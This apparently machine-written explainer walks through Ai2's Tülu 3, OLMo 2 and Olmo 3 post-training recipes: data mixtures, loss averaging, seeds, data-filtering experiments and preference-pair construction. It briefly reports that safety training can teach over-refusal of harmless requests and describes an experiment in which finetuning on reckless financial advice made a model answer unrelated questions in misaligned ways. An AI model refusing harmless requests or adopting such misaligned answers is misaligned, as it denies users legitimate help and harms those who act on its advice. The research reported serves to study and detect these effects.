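# How the Tülu 3 and OLMo post-training recipes work, stage by stage, and what student exercises leave out

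## What the recipes are and how their stages fit together

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are families of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research laboratory. Ai2 published each family with the materials for reproducing it: training data, code, and the saved weights (a checkpoint) from the end of each stage. The most instructive materials concern post-training, which turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers rarely publish their post-training materials. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of 20 November 2024, no model in the top 50 of the public leaderboard ChatBotArena had released its post-training data.

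### Base models, log-probabilities and policies

The first stage is pretraining, in which an optimizer adjusts the model's weights over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports using 4.05 trillion tokens for the 7B version of OLMo 2 and 6.6 trillion for the 32B version, where B stands for billions of parameters. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may produce "Paris" or four more quiz questions, since many web pages contain lists of quiz questions.

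Post-training changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so that the model becomes more likely to answer a question than to follow it with another quiz question, and more likely to give a good answer than a bad one. It takes less time than pretraining. For Olmo 3 32B, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts pretraining at about 47 days and post-training at about 9, on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs. The 9 days include several runs of each stage at different settings.

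Pretraining and post-training are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because an Olmo "base model" has already trained on a fair amount of the kind of material used in post-training. Both Olmo generations end pretraining with a midtraining phase on selected data. For OLMo 2, that selection included 17 billion tokens of instruction data and the training split of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

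Every training objective in these recipes works on one quantity, the log-probability of a response. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

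If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the response is their product, 0.36, and its log probability is the sum of their logarithms (−0.69, −0.22 and −0.11), or −1.02. Since every term is negative or zero, long responses have large negative totals even when each token is likely, which causes problems later. For example, 200 tokens at 0.9 each total about −21.

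The symbol π stands for the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the model seen as a distribution over responses. A policy might give "Paris." a probability of 70%, "The capital of France is Paris." 20%, and share the remaining 10% among everything else. Training moves that distribution, and the recipes do it in three ways:

- Supervised finetuning (SFT) raises the log-probability of responses that somebody has supplied.
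- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. It raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model produce its own responses, has a program check them, and makes the ones that pass more probable.

The last two need a brake. A policy that chases a reward without any restraint can end up a long way from the fluent model it started as, so the trainers keep a frozen copy from before the stage, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Lambert and colleagues write the standard objective as the reward minus a KL penalty:

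maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses drawn from the policy, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has one right answer (reward 1) and one wrong answer (reward 0), and the reference model gives each 50%. Training moves the policy to 90% on the right answer. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At β = 0.1, a value that Walsh and colleagues used for OLMo 2, the penalty is only 0.037, far less than the 0.4 gain in reward. At β = 1 the penalty cancels almost the entire gain, and the best policy under the objective would put only 73% on the right answer. DPO builds the same reference model and β into its loss.

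Training responses also differ in who wrote them. If the prompt asks for a haiku about rain, two haikus sampled from the model that DPO is about to train are on-policy data, while a haiku by GPT-4o or a poet is off-policy data. On-policy pairs are useful because they contain the mistakes this particular model makes. In practice, the term is used a little loosely. For example, Walsh and colleagues sampled their on-policy responses from development versions of the OLMo 2 SFT models, which are close but not identical to the final checkpoint.

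### The models and what Ai2 released

For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI finetuned a model on written demonstrations, trained a reward model (a model that scores responses) on human preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the finetuned model's scores. Ai2's Tülu 2 and Hugging Face's Zephyr-β, both from 2023, shortened this to supervised finetuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimization (DPO).

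Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024 at 8B and 70B, and added a 405B version later. All three start from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. For each size, Ai2 released the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, the final stage. It also released the SFT mixture, a separate preference mixture for each size, the RLVR prompts, the training code, and tools for evaluation and decontamination (removing training items that overlap with evaluation items). Meta has released Llama 3.1's weights but not its pretraining data, so outsiders can only partly determine whether a skill came from Tülu 3's data or from Meta's.

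OLMo 2 closes that gap because Ai2 also trained the base models. The checkpoint names include dates, 1124 for the 7B and 13B models and 0325 for the 32B. Design for Online's *OLMo 2 32B* (2026), an entry in a model directory, dates the 32B to 13 March 2025. There is also a 1B model, which uses the same SFT mixture as the 32B. The release includes the full pretraining data, the data for each post-training stage, code, training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

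Olmo 3 followed on 20 November 2025, and this time one base model at two sizes, 7B and 32B, leads to three kinds of finished model:

- Olmo 3 Think (7B and 32B) generates a long passage of step-by-step reasoning before its answer.
- Olmo 3 Instruct (7B at first) answers directly, for chat and for calling external functions, where waiting for the reasoning would cost more than it brings.
- Olmo 3 RL-Zero (7B) skips SFT and DPO altogether and goes from the base model straight to RLVR, in separate versions for math, code, instruction following and a general mix.

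RL-Zero is mainly a research tool. Ettinger and colleagues point out that most open work on RLVR starts from base models with undisclosed training data, so the midtraining set may include a benchmark, and then even meaningless rewards can appear to work. They therefore removed overlap between the RL-Zero prompts and the pretraining and midtraining data.

A 12 December 2025 update to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement added the 3.1 versions. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B comes from continuing the same reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B applies the 7B Instruct recipe to the larger model. Two RL-Zero versions, for math and code, had longer runs. The post-training datasets for all of these models are called Dolci, with a separate set for each stage of Think and Instruct.

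### The stages side by side

Lambert and colleagues count four stages, the first of which is choosing prompts. This stage involves no training, but every later stage uses those prompts.

| Stage | Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Public datasets plus synthetic prompts for target skills; overlap with evaluations found by matching runs of eight tokens | Tülu 3's prompts with small changes and stricter attention to licenses | Prompts for math, code, instruction following and chat | Prompts for everyday chat and function calling |
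| Supervised finetuning | Responses by people and by strong models; SFT | Tülu 3's mixture, adapted; SFT | Synthetic responses with long reasoning; SFT | Direct responses, with added function-calling data; SFT |
| Preference tuning | On-policy and off-policy pairs; length-normalized DPO | Pairs from a pool of models, including on-policy responses; DPO | Pairs built for contrast by delta learning; DPO | Delta-learning pairs, plus multi-turn pairs and control of length; DPO |
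| Reinforcement learning | Math problems and instructions with checkable constraints; RLVR with PPO | The same kinds of prompt; RLVR with PPO (7B, 13B) or GRPO (1B, 32B) | Math, code, instruction following and chat; RLVR in Ai2's OlmoRL framework | Prompts that refine core skills; RLVR in the OlmoRL framework |

Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. Delta learning pairs responses from a stronger and a weaker model and relies on the gap between them. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a second, learned model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops that model and compares several responses to the same prompt. The entry for chat under Olmo 3 Think uses "verifiable" loosely, since no program can check a conversation the way it checks a sum. Ettinger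 and colleagues describe their prompts as spanning verifiable and non-verifiable domains.

Each stage starts from the weights of the previous stage's final checkpoint. Later stages can also depend on earlier ones for data. In Tülu 3, the finished SFT model writes some of the responses in the preference pairs, so changing the SFT mixture makes the existing pairs slightly out of date. Preference pairs are also used to train reward models, as Walsh and colleagues did with the OLMo 2 preference data for the 7B and 13B sizes. A program sets the reward in RLVR, but the reward model gives PPO's expected-reward estimator a better starting point. The Tülu 3 release includes a reward model for the same reason. GRPO doesn't need a reward model for this purpose.

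The training stages share one pool of prompts. Lambert and colleagues collected about 23 million and used about 940,000 of them in SFT. They reused some of those in DPO and kept some datasets for preference tuning only. They used one set, which adds checkable constraints to older instructions, in DPO and RLVR but never in SFT. Because they had allocated other prompts to the preference stage, they stopped enlarging the SFT mixture even though the average score was still rising with more data.

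The order also makes sense because RLVR can reinforce a correct response only if the model sometimes produces one, and the earlier stages make that more likely. Ettinger and colleagues argue that their preference stage improves Olmo 3 Think beyond what SFT alone achieves and also prepares it for reinforcement learning. The sequence SFT, DPO, RLVR worked for these teams, but it isn't mathematically required, and RL-Zero starts reinforcement learning from a base model.

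The recipes also include an evaluation suite, which runs alongside all the stages. Lambert and colleagues split the Tülu 3 suite into development benchmarks, which guided their decisions, and unseen benchmarks, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. The unseen benchmarks make it possible to tell whether a recipe is better or just fitted to the development benchmarks.

### After Olmo 3

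No later Olmo release has replaced the Olmo 3 recipe. The nearest candidate is Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that Ai2 announced on 5 March 2026 in *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). It is close to Olmo 3 7B, but recurrent layers, which keep a compact running summary of the text, replace three quarters of the attention layers. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the existing post-training recipe to the model as a proof of concept, and Ai2 (2026) released the base, SFT and DPO stages.

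The outcome was uneven. Nathan Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 work, reported in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the hybrid did substantially better than Olmo 3 on knowledge and substantially worse on extended reasoning, even though its base model was the stronger of the two. He guesses that much of the early post-training data is text from stronger "teacher" models and that a different architecture may need different teachers, but he calls the cause an open research question. The earlier transfer, from Llama 3.1 to OLMo 2, went more smoothly. Walsh and colleagues found that all the stages carried over, though OLMo 2 needed considerably higher learning rates. A recipe tuned on one base model seems to be a good starting point for another, but it may still need reworking.

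On 9 October 2026 Ai2 said the next Olmo was still in pretraining and had a hybrid design that also routes each token through only some of the model's components. Ai2's *Latest research* list showed no new main Olmo model by 25 November 2026. Lambert has since left Ai2, and he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never got another big post-training project going there after Olmo 3.

These models are now weak compared with the frontier, and their published comparisons are dated. Tülu 3 70B, for example, was compared with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. LLMBase's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* page, which relays measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives the strongest Olmo reasoning model 59.1% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 6.0% on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and zero on Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line tasks). An overall ranking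 is harder to give. LLMBase lists a composite intelligence score of 13.9, while Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* page lists 7.1 on an unnamed "previous version" of the firm's index, so the two figures are probably on different scales. The firm's own Japanese-language page, *Olmo 3.1 32B Thinkの知能、性能、料金の分析*, has no score for the current version, 5.0. OLMo 2 32B ranked 290th of 365 models on the Artificial Analysis index in the listing that Design for Online assessed in May 2026. The frontier has advanced since then. A podcast listing on radio.dk dates Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November 2026, eleven months after Olmo 3.1.

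## Supervised finetuning: the mixtures and how they were tuned

The loss in supervised finetuning is the negative log-probability of a supplied response y to a prompt x:

L = −log π(y|x)

Pretraining minimizes the same loss over whole documents. In SFT, the prompt serves as context but its tokens are left out of the loss, so the model is trained to answer questions rather than write them. In a conversation with several turns, only the assistant's turns count toward the loss.

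SFT changes the model most on response tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for a correct token is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so it is −0.5 at 50% and −0.1 at 90%.

The loss doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. If a worked solution contains an arithmetic error, the model learns the error along with the rest. Much of the work at this stage therefore goes into deciding where the responses come from and how many examples each skill gets.

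### The Tülu 3 mixture

Lambert and colleagues kept a prompt's existing response if a person or a frontier model had written it. They took only the GPT-4 responses from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with several chatbot models. They threw out empty responses and any that mentioned a model or its developer, presumably so that Tülu wouldn't introduce itself as ChatGPT.

When a prompt had no response, or had one written by a weaker model, the Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o write a new response. Many of the prompts without responses were "persona" prompts, which GPT-4o had written while playing one of about 250,000 invented people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to the persona programming problems. The team wrote the answers to 24 fixed prompts by hand and included each prompt and its answer ten times.

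The finished mixture has 939,344 examples. Adding up the datasets in each category gives these shares:

| Category | Examples | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 334,252 | 36% | Persona math problems, NuminaMath, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15% | Evol CodeAlpaca, persona Python problems |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant |
| Safety and noncompliance | 110,983 | 12% | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
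| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% | Aya |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | 3% | Persona instructions with checkable constraints |

The shares don't follow from what was available. OpenMathInstruct 2 alone offers almost 22 million problems, and the team used 50,000 of them.

To set the proportions, the team first trained Llama 3.1 on the older Tülu 2 mixture and looked for the skills on which it trailed the best models of the time. For each of those skills, they collected data and trained a specialist model, ignoring every other evaluation. The specialist's score served as an approximate upper bound for that skill. If a general model and the math specialist are both poor at math, the problem is in the math data or the base model. If only the general model is poor at math, the other data in the mixture is probably lowering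 its score.

The team then merged the specialist mixtures into a first general mixture and revised it over several rounds, adding or removing datasets where a skill lagged and shrinking very large ones. The first three intermediate versions added data and raised scores. The next two removed examples that overlapped with the evaluations, and the team accepted the slightly lower scores that resulted.

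Replacing the Tülu 2 mixture with the Tülu 3 mixture raised the average over twelve benchmarks from 48.3 to 60.1 on the 8B model and from 63.6 to 72.6 on the 70B model. RLHFlow's SFT model, also trained on a Llama 3 8B base, averaged 56.0, about four points below Tülu 3 8B. However, Tülu 3 scored 93.1 on safety and RLHFlow scored 43.5, and without the safety score the two models have nearly the same average. Tülu 3 was 20 points better at following precise instructions, while RLHFlow was better on both math benchmarks and on general knowledge.

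### What each kind of data contributes

After settling the mixture, Lambert and colleagues removed one kind of data at a time and retrained the 8B model. In the results below, AlpacaEval 2 is the rate at which an LLM judge (a language model that compares responses in place of a person) prefers the model's chat answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks.

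| Benchmark | Full mixture | No WildChat | No persona data | No math data | No safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 70.1 | 53.6 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 64.1 | 76.9 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 31.8 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
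| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 74.7 |

Removing the safety data lowers the safety score by 18 points but has surprisingly little effect on the other eleven benchmarks, which lose about half a point on average. Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, for example by teaching it to refuse harmless requests. To guard against that, the safety data includes contrastive prompts, which resemble requests the model should refuse but are fine to answer. The team found that these reduced unnecessary refusals.

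WildChat matters most for chat. Removing it lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 7.5 and most other scores slightly.

Removing the persona data has one large effect, a 19-point drop on IFEval. The persona instructions make up only 3% of the mixture, but the team built them from the 25 types of constraint that IFEval itself uses, so the ablation can't separate a general improvement in following instructions from practice on the benchmark's own constraints. The evidence is weaker for the other target skills. HumanEval and MATH drop by less than two points. Lambert and colleagues include GSM8K among the skills that suffer without persona data, but in their own results its score rises from 76.2 to 76.8 when that data is removed. The mixture still contained NuminaMath and OpenMathInstruct 2, which may have taught the same math skills.

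Removing all the math data lowers the GSM8K score by 12 points and the MATH score by 8. These drops are probably due to the loss of math data in particular, rather than to the mixture being more than a third smaller, because scores outside math barely move.

The base model made a bigger difference than the math data did, so comparing two SFT mixtures on different base models mostly measures the difference between the base models. When the team trained other base models on the full mixture, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 on MATH, 18 points above Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, scored 56.4, beating even Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 53.7 after the same SFT.

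To test the effect of data quantity, the team trained on subsamples that kept the proportions of the full mixture. With more data, GSM8K scores rose strongly and the average rose too, but scores fell on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Settings, seeds and averaged models

The final settings are ordinary. The 8B and 70B models both trained for two epochs (passes over the data) in batches of 128 sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 14,700 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose over the first 3% of training and then fell linearly. It peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70B model. The 8B run took 6 hours on 32 GPUs (192 GPU-hours), and the 70B run took 50 hours on 64 GPUs (3,200 GPU-hours).

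These are small amounts of compute for language model training, so the team could repeat runs changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Five 8B runs had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1. Three 70B runs varied much more, with average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6.

The four ablations above moved the 8B average by 1.2 to 2.1 points, well outside the range across 8B seeds. At 70B, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Lambert and colleagues kept the best run at each size, so the published 70B SFT score of 72.6 is about a point higher than a typical run would give. The nine-point gain over the Tülu 2 mixture is still far too large for seed variation to explain.

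Tülu 3 also tried averaging the weights of models trained with different seeds, known as a model soup. At 8B, the best soup scored 60.2 and the best single run 60.1. At 70B, the soup scored 72.5 and the single run 72.6. Because averaging did not reliably improve scores, Tülu 3 used the single runs.

Averaging worked better earlier in training. For each of six data mixtures, Walsh and colleagues merged three OLMo 2 midtraining runs that had seen the same data in different orders. On their main set of multiple-choice tests, the merged model beat the best single run for every mixture, by 0.3 to 2 points. They conclude that merging is consistently as good as or better than any single run, but with one of the mixtures, the GSM8K score fell from 60.5 to 43.0 after merging.

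The chat template, the fixed text that marks where each turn begins and ends, had a modest effect. On an early version of the mixture, five templates scored between 51.6 and 53.0. The best one ended each assistant message with an end-of-text marker instead of a line break, but the team rejected it because it could have caused inconsistencies in later stages. They instead used the Tülu 2 template with a line break removed, which scored 52.8. The top four templates are within 0.4 points, about as much as changing the random seed affects the score at 8B. Only the Llama 3 template, at 51.6, was clearly worse.

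### Adding up the loss

A less visible choice is how to combine the losses of many examples into one number. Early in the project, the Tülu 3 team noticed that models trained with their own code, Open-Instruct, performed differently from models trained in other setups, such as on TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. They traced most of the gap to how Hugging Face's Transformers library averaged the loss.

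A batch of 128 sequences usually doesn't fit on the available GPUs, so the trainer processes a few sequences at a time (a micro-batch), accumulates the gradients, and updates the weights at the end of the batch. The library averaged the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch, then averaged those means across micro-batches. This would be harmless if all responses were equally long.

Suppose one response has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, or 20 in total, and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, or 50 in total. If both fit into one micro-batch, the mean loss per token is (20 + 50) / 110, or 0.64. If the GPU processes them one at a time and averages their means, the loss is (20/10 + 50/100) / 2, or 1.25.

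| Aggregation | Loss | Weight of each token in the 10-token response | Weight of each token in the 100-token response | Total weight of the short response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.64 | 1/110 | 1/110 | 9% |
| Mean per example, then over examples | 1.25 | 1/20 | 1/200 | 50% |
| Sum over tokens | 70 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

When the loss is averaged within each example, a token in a short response counts ten times as much as a token in a response ten times as long. In a mixture such as Tülu 3's, this gives more weight to tokens from sources with very short answers, such as the classic language tasks in FLAN v2, than to tokens from long worked solutions to math problems.

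Either weighting is a legitimate objective, but the library's result depended on how many sequences went into each micro-batch. Two people could use the same data, learning rate and batch size and still train on different objectives because one had a GPU with more memory. Splitting a batch across several GPUs causes a similar problem.

Lambert and colleagues avoided it by summing the token losses. The sum is 20 + 50 = 70 whether or not the examples share a micro-batch. Because the sum is much larger than the mean, the learning rate needs retuning. They compared loss types, learning rates and numbers of epochs by training Llama 3.0 on the Tülu 2 mixture, and chose the sum with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. To their surprise, training beyond two epochs did not improve results further. Weighting every token equally also generally worked better on their early mixtures.

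### What OLMo 2 changed

The first OLMo 2 mixture, used for the 7B and 13B models, is almost the same as the Tülu 3 mixture. It has 939,104 examples, 240 fewer than Tülu 3's. The Tülu 3 mixture includes 240 hand-written answers, counting repeats, so Walsh and colleagues probably removed those.

The OLMo 2 team also tried a much larger cut, removing all of Aya and the non-English WildChat conversations, because the model isn't meant to be multilingual. The average score fell by about half a point, so they put the data back. They take this as a sign that the mixture is well balanced and hard to improve by dropping subsets that look irrelevant. The effect is small, but it at least shows that the multilingual data wasn't lowering the average.

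The second mixture, for the 1B and 32B models, has 866,138 examples and reflects two changes. The team removed instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, which were left over from synthetic data generation and were associated with models making up cutoff dates and beginning answers with "As an AI language model". To reduce wrong answers in the persona math data, the team also collected five completions for each problem and kept the problem only if a majority agreed on the answer. This removes problems that the generating model answers inconsistently, but mistakes it makes consistently can still get through.

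The SFT learning rates needed more adjustment than the data. For the 7B model, the team tried 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁵ and chose 2 × 10⁻⁵, four times the rate for Tülu 3 8B. They tried five values each for the 13B and 32B models and chose 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 4 × 10⁻⁶. Those two rates are close to the 5 × 10⁻⁶ used for Tülu 3 8B, even though larger models usually need lower rates. Tülu 3 70B used 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The published settings aren't entirely consistent. The highest learning rate in Walsh and colleagues' table of 7B configurations is 1 × 10⁻⁵, half the rate they mark as final. The same table lists a warm-up over 30% of training, ten times the Tülu 3 value.

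The table also compares the sum and the mean directly. With three epochs at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, the sum scored 49.76 and the mean 48.25. Three runs with the same listed settings differ by at most 0.4, so a gap of 1.5 is probably real. It may still exaggerate the advantage of summing, because the team tried the mean only at low learning rates, and a higher one might have worked better.

### A rerun of the OLMo 2 recipe

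The choice between sum and mean came up again when researchers outside Ai2 repeated the recipe. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) studied whether one can tell from a finished model which documents it was trained on. They reran the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 extra documents substituted into the data, and held out a similar document for each one as a comparison. Then they put their model and Ai2's original through the official SFT, DPO and RLVR stages.

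Their SFT settings match those in Ai2's log, including a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and a warm-up of 3%, which suggests that the 30% warm-up in the OLMo 2 table is a misprint. But they averaged the loss over each micro-batch of two sequences, while Ai2's logged run summed it. Averaging was the default in the version of Ai2's code that they ran, so leaving out a single option is enough to cause this difference.

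With micro-batches of two, a token's weight within its micro-batch depends on the length of the other response. Each token of a 10-token response has a weight of 1/110 if the other response has 100 tokens, and 1/20 if it also has 10. Banaei and colleagues used the mean for both of their models, so the comparison between the two is fair, but their SFT models are not exact reproductions of Ai2's.

Other obstacles to an exact copy were outside the group's control. The logged SFT run started from a checkpoint that Ai2 hasn't published. The names of Ai2's reinforcement learning experiments contain learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while the published commands use 5 × 10⁻⁷. The group had to guess at some settings even though OLMo 2's recipe is one of the most open.

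Their main result also gives some indication of how deeply SFT changes a model. For documents the model had seen once in midtraining, the log-probability rose by an average of 0.0221 per token relative to the held-out partner, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The difference was 0.0155 after SFT, which involved almost two million presentations of instruction data, and 0.0196, or 89% of the original value, in the final model after two further stages. Individual documents became harder to identify, but most of the average difference remained.

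### Supervised finetuning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 needed two kinds of SFT data because its finished models answer in different ways. Dolci Think SFT, for the reasoning models, consists of synthetic examples in which long reasoning comes before the answer. Ettinger and colleagues aimed it at math, coding, instruction following and general conversation, and released separate versions for the 7B and 32B models. The 7B version has roughly 2.5 million examples, judging by an experiment in which the researchers Rosser and Lee drew a 1% sample and got about 25,000. That is more than twice the size of the Tülu 3 mixture, and some examples exceed 8,192 tokens, double the maximum length in Tülu 3's SFT.

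The loss treats the reasoning as part of the response. If an example has 4,800 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, the reasoning makes up 96% of the tokens that the model learns to predict. SFT therefore mostly trains the model to work through problems, and much less to write the answer that a user wants to read.

A midtrained Olmo 3 can already do some of this, because its midtraining data includes reasoning and instructions, but it does so much more reliably after SFT. Rosser and Lee collected 701 responses from the midtrained 7B model and found that 35% had a single, clean boundary between the reasoning and the answer, compared with 99.6% for the published Think SFT model. They also had a language model judge whether each response was a usable answer from an assistant, and the share that passed rose from 14.5% before SFT to 98% after it.

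The model learns from Dolci Instruct SFT to answer without a reasoning passage. Ettinger and colleagues added data made specifically for function calling, which is rare in ordinary chat data. If a user asks about the weather in Oslo, for example, the model has to produce a structured request that names a weather function and the city. A program runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses in its answer.

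### Trying to remove behaviors by filtering the data

Developers may have less control over what a model learns in SFT than the Tülu 3 ablations suggest. In those ablations, removing the data for a skill lowered that skill and left the others mostly alone. But when Rosser and Lee tried to remove unwanted habits from Olmo 3 7B by finding and deleting the examples that teach them, it didn't work in most cases.

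Full SFT took too much compute to repeat many times, so they used a smaller run as a substitute. They dropped examples longer than 8,192 tokens, took their 1% sample from the rest, and trained the midtrained model on it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They picked seven behaviors that were stronger after SFT, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. A language model scored each behavior on 100 questions.

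To find the responsible examples, they used four kinds of method:

- An LLM judge read each example and rated how much it might encourage the behavior.
- A probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations, scored each example for signs of the behavior.
- An activation method compared how SFT shifted the model's activations on the example and on questions that bring out the behavior.
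- A gradient method called EKFAC estimated how much training on the example had influenced the behavior.

For each behavior, they removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of the examples, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For most behaviors, targeted removal did no better than random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contain wording like "your feelings are valid", so removing the top 10% should have been more than enough, yet the model used the phrase as often as before. They also stripped the bold markers from every example, and the share of answers with bold text stayed the same.

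Bad detection methods could produce the same result, so Rosser and Lee tested theirs on a dataset where they knew which examples were harmful. They mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture made the model give misaligned answers 18.7% of the time, even to unrelated questions. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 highest-ranked examples lowered it to 12.2% with EKFAC, 2.7% with the probe and zero with the LLM judge. EKFAC did little better than random removal, so its failure on Olmo 3 means little, but the judge and the probe can find responsible examples when a distinct group of them exists.

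There may be no such group for the broad behaviors. Rosser and Lee trained the midtrained model only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. The political lean and the habit of presenting both sides appeared in both cases. They favor the explanation that midtraining, whose data includes Tülu 3's data, had already given the model a set of assistant personas, each with its own habits, and that almost any SFT data brings one out. A competing explanation is that every example teaches a little of the behavior, so no subset is responsible.

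One further experiment supports the first explanation, though not decisively. When the filtering was repeated for two behaviors, starting from a version of the model from before midtraining, it worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. A model trained on less assistant-like text seems to depend more on the SFT data.

Refusal was the exception. Filtering reduced it, training on coding or reasoning problems alone didn't increase it, and adding the removed examples to the coding data brought it back. This fits the Tülu 3 ablation, in which removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points. Both results suggest that refusal, unlike a general assistant manner, depends on specific examples in the SFT set.

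The negative result may not generalize, because it comes from a substitute model. That model produced usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Think SFT model, and was trained on a hundredth of the data. With so little training, SFT may mainly bring out behavior the model learned in midtraining. Training on the full dataset could teach habits that the small sample doesn't, and filtering might then have more to remove.

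## Building on-policy preference data in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

The next stage, DPO, trains on preference pairs. Most public datasets of these pairs were small, so Lambert et al. and Walsh et al. generated their own. Language models wrote the responses, and another language model, the LLM judge, rated them in place of a human annotator.

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 both adapted a method from *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a dataset of the same name. The dataset has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from different models and ratings by GPT-4. GPT-4 gave overall scores to one response at a time. It also scored several aspects of quality separately, with all four responses shown together so that it could compare them and apply the same standard.

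The team also trained reward models on UltraFeedback combined with other open datasets. Accuracy was 3.1% higher than with UltraFeedback alone when they used the overall scores, and 4.2% higher when they used the aspect scores. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of scoring several aspects from the benefit of seeing the responses side by side.

### From a prompt to a preference pair

The Tülu 3 pipeline has four steps:

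1. The team selects a prompt. Some prompts come from the SFT mixture, some from the same sources but without having been part of SFT, and some from elsewhere, including UltraFeedback.
2. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 22, each write a response. For some prompts, the Tülu 3 SFT model writes one of the responses.
3. GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
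4. The team averages each response's four ratings. The response with the highest mean becomes the chosen one, and a random draw from those with lower means supplies the rejected one.

The last step, called binarization, follows a method that the company Argilla had applied to UltraFeedback.

The Tülu 3 team updated UltraFeedback's model pool by switching some models to newer versions, adding stronger ones and replacing those that were no longer accessible. Geng and Lambert (2026) call the result a strong model pool in *Research in the Wild*, which is true of its best models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. But the pool also contains InternLM2.5 1.8B and older chat models such as MPT 7B and Falcon 7B, so a random draw of four often mixes good and poor responses.

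GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the 22 models in the pool. A random draw of four models includes it 18% of the time, and it then rates its own response against three others. If it favors its own style, some of the labels will reflect that.

GPT-4o rates the responses on one aspect at a time. Each prompt contains the instruction, a scoring guide and, as in UltraFeedback, all four responses together, although the system prompt asks for separate evaluations. The printed template numbers the responses from 2 to 5 but asks for ratings of texts 1 to 4, so the numbering needs correcting before reuse.

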